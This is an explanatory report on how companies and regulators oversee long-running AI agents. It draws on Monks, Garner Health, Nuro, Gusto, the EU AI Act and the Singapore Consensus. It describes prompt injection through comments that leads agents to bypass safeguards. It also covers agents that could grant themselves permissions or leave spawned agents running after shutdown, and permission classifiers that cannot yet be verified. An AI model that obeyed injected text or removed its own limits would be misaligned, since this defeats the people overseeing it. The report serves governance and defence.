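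Early next year, a client that ter Haar did not name will move its social media work onto the new system, including answering and moderating comments. Strangers may put instructions for the agents in their comments, an attack known as prompt injection. SAP's *AI Agent Sprawl* (2026) refers to publicly reported cases in which malicious instructions led agents to bypass their safeguards. An agent that replies to comments should therefore have access to unpublished campaigns or customer records only if it needs them for its replies.

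### Fifty ideas, five of them usable

Engagement data can't help anyone choose between ideas before publication. Ter Haar says agents can produce 50 ideas that suit the brand and the brief in ten minutes, and most of them are usable. When Monks' marketers ask for something bolder, they get another 50 that look interesting on paper, "but maybe only five are OK". This is one executive's rough estimate, but it shows that the effort lies in choosing between ideas.

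If an expert needs six minutes to judge an idea, judging 50 takes five hours. If only five are usable, the expert spends an hour for each usable idea. If 45 were usable, as might happen with a conventional brief, the expert would spend less than seven minutes for each. The agents' ten minutes hardly matter in either case. An expert who can think of a good bold idea in less than an hour would save time by not asking the agents.

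The expert will also make mistakes. Suppose the expert recognises four of the five good ideas and wrongly accepts five of the 45 bad ones. The expert has then judged 44 of the 50 ideas correctly, but five of the nine ideas on the shortlist are bad. A second agent could reduce the expert's work by removing obviously weak ideas first, but it would have to keep the unusual good ones. Monks is testing models tuned for creative work, and for now relies heavily on experts to choose.

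People are tempted to skip this judgement when work moves faster. Planning cycles at Monks that used to take two weeks now take two days, and people in strategy and creative teams are inclined to let the agent do the job instead of working through the problem with it. Managers are discussing whether to "reintroduce some friction" so that staff contribute their own views. But salaries and model usage now come out of the same budget, so money spent on human review can't be spent on more agent work.

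S4 has cut about 800 jobs over the past year. According to MarketBeat's summary, the savings came from cuts in back-office work and in jobs that S4 does not bill to clients, so there is no evidence that S4 has dismissed the experts who choose the ideas.

Executives may also underestimate how tiring such work is. In the McKinsey survey, 47% of middle managers and staff below them reported at least one negative effect of using AI, such as mental fatigue or too much output to deal with. Among executives and senior managers below the top level, 31% did.

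### What engineers at Garner Health, Nuro and Gusto keep for themselves

Garner Health introduced Claude Code in February 2026 for all 550 employees, in every department. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the company connected it to Salesforce (sales records), Zendesk (support requests) and Snowflake (company data). Garner encourages employees to spend about two hours a week automating the most repetitive parts of their jobs. If everyone did, this would take 1,100 hours a week, the working time of about 27 full-time employees, and someone would later have to maintain what they built.

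Garner's engineers use a standard workflow. An agent takes a task, gathers information and saves it with the code, tries to disprove its assumptions, then starts building. It pauses for a person only when it needs information it cannot find. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering, says it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of what people and agents do). His reasoning is sound, because an unusual run is easier to notice when most runs follow the same steps.

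But telemetry helps only if the person reading it can recognise a mistake. An engineer can see that an agent changed the price in a sales record without knowing that the new price is wrong. Vorwerck gives no examples or results from Garner's sales, support or finance staff. Garner's example therefore shows that a company can give agents to every department, but not how well they work outside engineering.

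Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, and Gusto, which serves small businesses, use Claude Code mainly in engineering and IT. All three companies let auto mode's classifier handle most approvals, but an engineer at each described an exception.

| Company | What the agents do with little supervision | What the engineer checks personally |
|---|---|---|
| Garner Health | Study the code and manage connections to outside systems | Messages to other people, such as email and Slack |
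| Nuro | Write code and run overnight experiments | Reviews of colleagues' pull requests, before they go out |
| Gusto | Investigate devices and audit logs | Changes to live infrastructure |

These are the engineers' own habits, and Vorwerck does not present them as company policy. A habit protects the company only while the engineer who has it is using the agent, so the most important exceptions belong in shared settings. Nuro's engineers already block the most dangerous commands there, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Gusto routes its agents' connections to other systems through a proxy, a checkpoint that limits which tools the agents can use and inspects their prompts.

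Each of the three exceptions concerns an action that affects other people or is hard to undo. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, weighs the time an agent saves against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don’t follow the same rules* (2026) reports that security staff still wanted people to oversee some similar actions, including system changes, access to sensitive data, payments and the granting of permissions. Permissions deserve special care because an agent that can grant them can remove its own limits.

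Monks' plan for community management goes further, since its agents would write to the public on a client's behalf. Magnussen does not let auto mode approve even a Slack message. Monks could begin with agents that draft replies for a person to send, and later let them answer routine questions on their own, such as when a shop opens.

Nuro is the clearest example of a long run guided by measured results. Its agents study cases the driving software missed, propose a change, run experiments and use the scores to decide what to try next. Unlike engagement, these scores come from an evaluation suite, so a bad idea can fail before it reaches a car. One agent started at 10 p.m. and had produced three pull requests by 5 a.m., though Vorwerck does not report how many Nuro merged.

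Anthropic chose these customers and published their accounts to promote auto mode, and none of the accounts describes a serious failure. The main figure on the classifier comes from one Gusto team, which found a blocked action in about 10% of the session transcripts it analyzed. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure does not show how many blocks were justified or how many harmful actions got through.

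Another customer story published by Anthropic describes how League, which builds health apps, cut the time it takes to assess a supplier's security from several weeks to 15 minutes. Claude judged 49 of the last 53 suppliers safe, and a person then signed them off. This division of work is sensible if the person examines the evidence. League could test that by slipping in a few suppliers it already knows to be unsafe.

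### Who owns an agent, and who can stop it

In a software team, the same few people often write the requirements, give the agent access and review the result. When an agent works across departments, different people do these jobs. Suppose the support team starts an agent that reads a complaint in Zendesk, looks up the customer in Snowflake and records too large a discount in Salesforce. Engineering built the agent's workflow, and sales is responsible for the record. Each team may assume that another one checked the amount.

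Companies disagree about who should answer for such a mistake. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. When an agent does something unintended, 28% of their organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner. The other respondents included 15% who were unsure. IT can explain how the agent got into Salesforce, but a sales manager is more likely to notice that the discount is wrong. It makes sense for the department that uses the agent to answer for its results, and for the owners of each system to control what the agent can do there. EU law will also require human oversight of some decisions about hiring and staff.

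The identity an agent uses also determines whose permissions it has and what happens when someone cuts off its access. The shares below add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several kinds of identity.

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations | Likely effect of disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| An application's identity | 52% | Stops everything that runs under that application's identity |
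| A shared service account | 43% | Stops every agent and program that uses the account |
| Its own identity | 36% | Stops only that agent |
| An employee's identity | 31% | May lock the employee out too |

An agent with its own identity is the easiest to supervise, because its actions appear under its own name and someone can stop it without interrupting other work. If a misbehaving agent shares an account with monthly invoicing, an administrator may hesitate to disable it. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 68% of organisations in the same survey could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. In addition, 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than they need, which was also part of the problem at PocketOS. Aembit, which commissioned the survey, sells access controls for agents and benefits from such findings.

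To stop agents, 49% of the organisations disable an identity or revoke its tokens, 42% shut down the computer environment the agent runs in, and 33% change its permissions while it is working. None of these measures finishes or undoes a task the agent has started. If someone stops an agent after it has emailed 300 of 1,000 customers, the owner needs a record of who received the message and has to decide what to do about the other 700.

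A few of Monks' clients want to keep every agent in one registry, where they could switch agents on and off, track what each one spends and rate its work. Clients also ask which models do the work, where the models come from and whether a contract covers them, and they want to see the prompts and reasoning. Most companies do not seem to have even a reliable list of their agents. In SAP's survey, fewer than half of respondents could see an inventory of their agents. SC Media's *Loss of control* reports an Okta survey in which 47% of 306 security executives were confident they could identify every agent. SAP and Okta both sell products for managing agents, but the two surveys agree.

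The registry that Monks' clients describe would still leave gaps. If clients based the ratings on engagement, the skin cream agent would score highly. Spending figures do not show which records an agent can change. Okta's Matt Immler recommends that every agent have a responsible human owner and clear limits on the data it can access and the decisions it can make. The registry should include the owner and these limits, and it should also cover any agents that a registered agent starts. Ter Haar's models already set up their own teams, so switching off only the first agent might leave the others running.

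If an agency runs an agent that publishes through a client's accounts, the client can probably block the accounts but not stop the agent. The contract should name two people who can act at any hour, one at the client to block the accounts and one at the agency to stop the agent. This is especially important if the agent answers comments at weekends.

Keeping the registry accurate could become a large job. Gartner, a research firm that SAP cites, expects the average Fortune 500 company to have more than 150,000 agents by 2028. The forecast depends heavily on what counts as an agent, but checking 150,000 entries for one minute each would take 2,500 hours. Expiry dates would reduce the work. If agents lost their access after three months unless their owners renewed it, abandoned agents would stop without anyone having to find them.

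## What the rules ask of human oversight: the EU AI Act and the Singapore Consensus

The engineers at Garner Health, Nuro and Gusto decided for themselves which actions a person should check. The European Union's AI Act will soon limit that freedom for uses of AI that can seriously affect people, such as hiring and lending. EU lawmakers wrote the Act before agents were common, and its articles on oversight do not mention long runs. Advice specifically for agents appeared in July 2026 as part of the Singapore Consensus, an international document that companies do not have to follow.

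### Which uses count as high-risk

The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU safety law, as some medical devices do. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers recruitment and managing workers, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

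Whether these rules apply depends on what a system is used for, not on how long or how independently it works. They cover a program that sorts job applications, even if it runs for only two seconds, but usually not a coding agent that runs unattended for three days. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

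A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks job candidates for recruiters, who can override it. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a main input to the decision and it could rank candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities lower.

The Commission published its guidelines in May 2026, and lawyers were still citing them as a draft in mid-November. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The draft covers only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on meeting the duties was to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*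 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Agents may get more attention later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed them in November as a possible topic for its work.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act will cover systems already in use by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear how this applies to an agent whose model changes every few months. A company that relies on the exception should record what it changed and when.

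### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use generally has both sets of duties.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The table's left column summarises the five abilities that the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists for the overseer. The right column suggests what each could mean in a run lasting days, since the Act gives no such examples.

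| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in a long run |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Alerts for unusual actions and a log short enough to read |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI output | Practice with errors that someone planted |
| Interpret the output correctly | Access to the evidence, not only the agent's summary |
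| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A pause before any step that nobody can undo |
| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping points between finished pieces of work |

Under the last row, the company has to be able to shut the agent down and know what it had already done.

These measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent that works alone for two days needs stronger ones than a tool that answers one question at a time. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Recital 73, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, mentions built-in limits "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*). A login token without permission to delete data would meet that description, but a written instruction to the agent, like the rules at PocketOS, would not.

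Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Losing a company's own records would not usually threaten any of these, even if the loss was expensive, so a company that wants to prevent such losses has to set its own rules.

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists duties to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, if the deployer controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative. If following the instructions may create a serious risk, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

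Giving an overseer real authority is harder than promising it. An overseer who needs a director's permission to stop a run has little authority at night, when the director may be unavailable. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that companies often cite an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the overseer has time to read the agent's work.

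### What the Singapore Consensus adds

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus after a meeting in May. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Consensus is, in its own words, "not a policy document", and it creates no legal duties. Its main report sets research priorities, and a companion report gives ten principles for managing agents.

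Principle 10, on human oversight, recommends that people make decisions at chosen points, because they cannot approve every action in a long run. The choice of points depends on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's framework for agents, which the companion report cites, lists four occasions for asking a person: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

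Reversibility is probably the most practical of these criteria, because a company can test it by trying to undo an action. An action's size is a poor guide to how reversible it is, since 10,000 lines of unmerged code are easier to undo than a sent one-line email.

Between these points, Principle 10 also offers the options of monitoring the agent as it works or reviewing many actions in one batch. For example, a person who reviews 200 customer addresses corrected by an agent can see that the same wrong postcode appears in 80 of them, which points to a fault in the process. In a single address, it may look like a typing error. The review has to happen before the company uses the addresses, so this method suits changes that can wait.

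The companion report's principle on interruption also helps with long runs. It describes a "containment ladder" from an IBM framework, which first slows an agent's use of tools, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. A supervisor who hesitates to stop a run after 40 hours may be more willing to block its access to customer data while someone investigates.

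Principle 10 also recommends that agents earn autonomy by proving reliable, so that supervisors can relax the approval requirements. This is sensible, but it takes more evidence than people might expect. After 100 runs without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 runs without an error. A run only counts if someone checked it properly, and a new model or harness makes the old record less relevant.

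The remaining method, AI-assisted oversight, has the weakest support. In their main report, Bengio and colleagues say research is urgently needed on how to verify AI systems that supervise other AI. Companies can still use a permission classifier, but nobody yet has a good general way to confirm that one works. Much of the companion report's evidence also comes from companies that sell agents and gain if customers approve fewer actions, though these companies know the most about how people use agents. The report calls for more research after deployment.

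### When many agents need the same person

Oversight saturates when agents need human attention faster than people can give it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the failures that can arise when agents interact. Australia's Gradient Institute wrote the framework for the country's industry department, but the framework does not commit the government to any policy.

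Interaction between agents can saturate human oversight even when the agents have made only one mistake. Suppose a purchasing agent passes a wrong price to 50 other agents, and each asks the same manager about the order that results. At five minutes per question, the manager needs more than four hours. If the agents proceed when nobody answers, most of the orders go out before the manager reaches them. The company could group questions that have the same cause and make agents wait for a reply. Waiting delays the work, so the company should also limit how many agents depend on one person.

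Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much control a company has:

- An insurer that processes claims with its own agents governs all of them and can stop the whole system.
- Companies that share a marketplace have agreed rules, but each can stop only its own agents.
- On the open internet there is no central authority, and a company may not know whose agent it is dealing with.

If a retailer's agent has ordered 500 chairs from a supplier's agent, pressing the stop button on the retailer's agent does not cancel the order. In a shared marketplace, the rules could let either side cancel within an hour. On the open internet, the retailer may have to restrict its agent in advance, for example to known suppliers and small orders. Bengio and colleagues recommend that whoever runs the software coordinating a chain of agents also oversee the whole chain. That works only if the other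 companies give that operator enough information and the power to pause their agents.

### Porting an internal tool

The AI Act requires little when an agent translates a company's expenses program into another language. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places most AI in the minimal-risk tier, which includes ordinary software work like this. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) notes that employers must still make sure staff who use AI understand it well enough, a duty that has applied since February 2025.

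A ported program with a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, would be a high-risk system regardless of whether a person or an agent wrote the code. If the old version was in use before December 2027, the company would have to consider whether a later port significantly changed the program's design. A faithful translation may not, but adding new ranking criteria probably would.

For the expenses program, Principle 10 supports leaving the agent alone for most of the run, because developers can discard its work. A person should decide what the agent can access before it starts. A person should also decide when staff move to the new version, because once it pays real expenses, going back to the old one does not recover money sent to the wrong account.

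### Publishing a client's social post

An ordinary advertisement is not high-risk, but the Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026. Providers of systems that generate content must mark it in a form that software can detect, and companies that publish deepfakes must label them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Monks' agents answer comments, people must be told they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious.

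AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a label, with exceptions that depend on human review or editorial responsibility. Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules* includes health among these matters. A post that promises softer skin probably needs no label, but one about treating eczema might. The exception for human review could tempt a busy agency to avoid the label by approving posts without reading them properly.

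Labelling a deepfake also doesn't excuse misleading advertising, according to the Commission's transparency guidelines, which Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes. Under the guidelines, a client that "merely commissions an advertising agency" is not a deployer, but Jones Walker thinks a brand that selects the tools or directs their use probably is. The clients who want to switch Monks' agents on and off may therefore take on a deployer's legal duties if they get that control.

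An agent that chooses which people see an advert for a particular job could fall under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The law firm Faegre Drinker lists general employer-branding adverts among its examples of uses that are not high-risk, provided they are not tied to a specific vacancy.

Under Principle 10, a person would decide before the agent publishes. Someone who knows the client's policy could approve a week's planned posts in one batch. Replies to complaints or medical questions can't wait for a weekly batch, so the agent should draft them for a person to send.

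### Ranking job applicants

This task is clearly high-risk, and both articles will apply to it from 2 December 2027. The employer must assign a capable overseer, monitor the agent, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using the agent. If existing employees are among the candidates, the employer must inform them and their representatives before it starts using the agent.

The law does not require anyone to read every application, so wrongful rejections can go unnoticed. Suppose an agent puts 50 of 1,000 applicants on a shortlist and wrongly rejects 5% of the others, or about 48 people. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist will find none of them. If the recruiter also reads 100 randomly chosen rejected applications, about five should be mistakes, and the chance of seeing at least one is over 99%.

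Even that sample is too small to reveal some kinds of unfairness. If applicants with disabilities make up 4% of those rejected, the sample will contain about four of them, too few to show whether the agent treats them worse. The employer would need a larger sample from that group, and would have to handle sensitive data about disability lawfully.

Under Principle 10, rejecting an applicant would be a decision point, because it matters a great deal to them and is hard to reverse once someone else has the job. A person should set the criteria before the agent starts, and review borderline cases and a sample of the rest before any rejection goes out. The agent can collect documents and arrange interviews without asking for approval each time.

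In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban's effect depends heavily on what counts as a human decision. If a manager approves 50 recommended dismissals in ten minutes, an average of 12 seconds each, it is hard to say that the manager decided anything. The EU's draft guidelines avoid part of this problem because they can classify a system as high-risk even when a person makes the final decision.

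### Can the law require what people do badly?

A duty to oversee agents assumes that people can do it. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. In their view, the Act assumes that a system stays much the same after release and that its output affects the world only through a person. Neither assumption holds for an agent that plans and acts for days.

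One reply to the evidence that people are poor supervisors is that Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly a duty to design systems well. If nobody can follow what a hiring agent does, the agent doesn't meet the requirement, and the provider has to slow it down, restrict it or make its work easier to inspect. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. Built-in limits also count as oversight measures, and they keep working when the overseer is tired. On this reading, the evidence is a reason to allow agents less freedom in high-risk uses, rather than to drop the duty.

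Another reply, from McClune (2026) in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, is that the overseer needs "a real job". An example is setting the selection criteria and examining rejected applications instead of clicking through 1,000 rankings. Principle 10 similarly reserves people's attention for fewer, more important decisions. No experiment has yet shown how many errors people catch under such an arrangement, though they seem very unlikely to catch fewer than they do with constant prompts.

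These replies answer much of the objection, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. An employer could have a trained overseer, a working stop button and six months of logs, and still miss most of an agent's mistakes. The Commission could address this by asking for test results in its guidance on the duties. Employers could start sooner by placing 20 strong applications from earlier years among the rejected ones and counting how many the recruiter reinstates.
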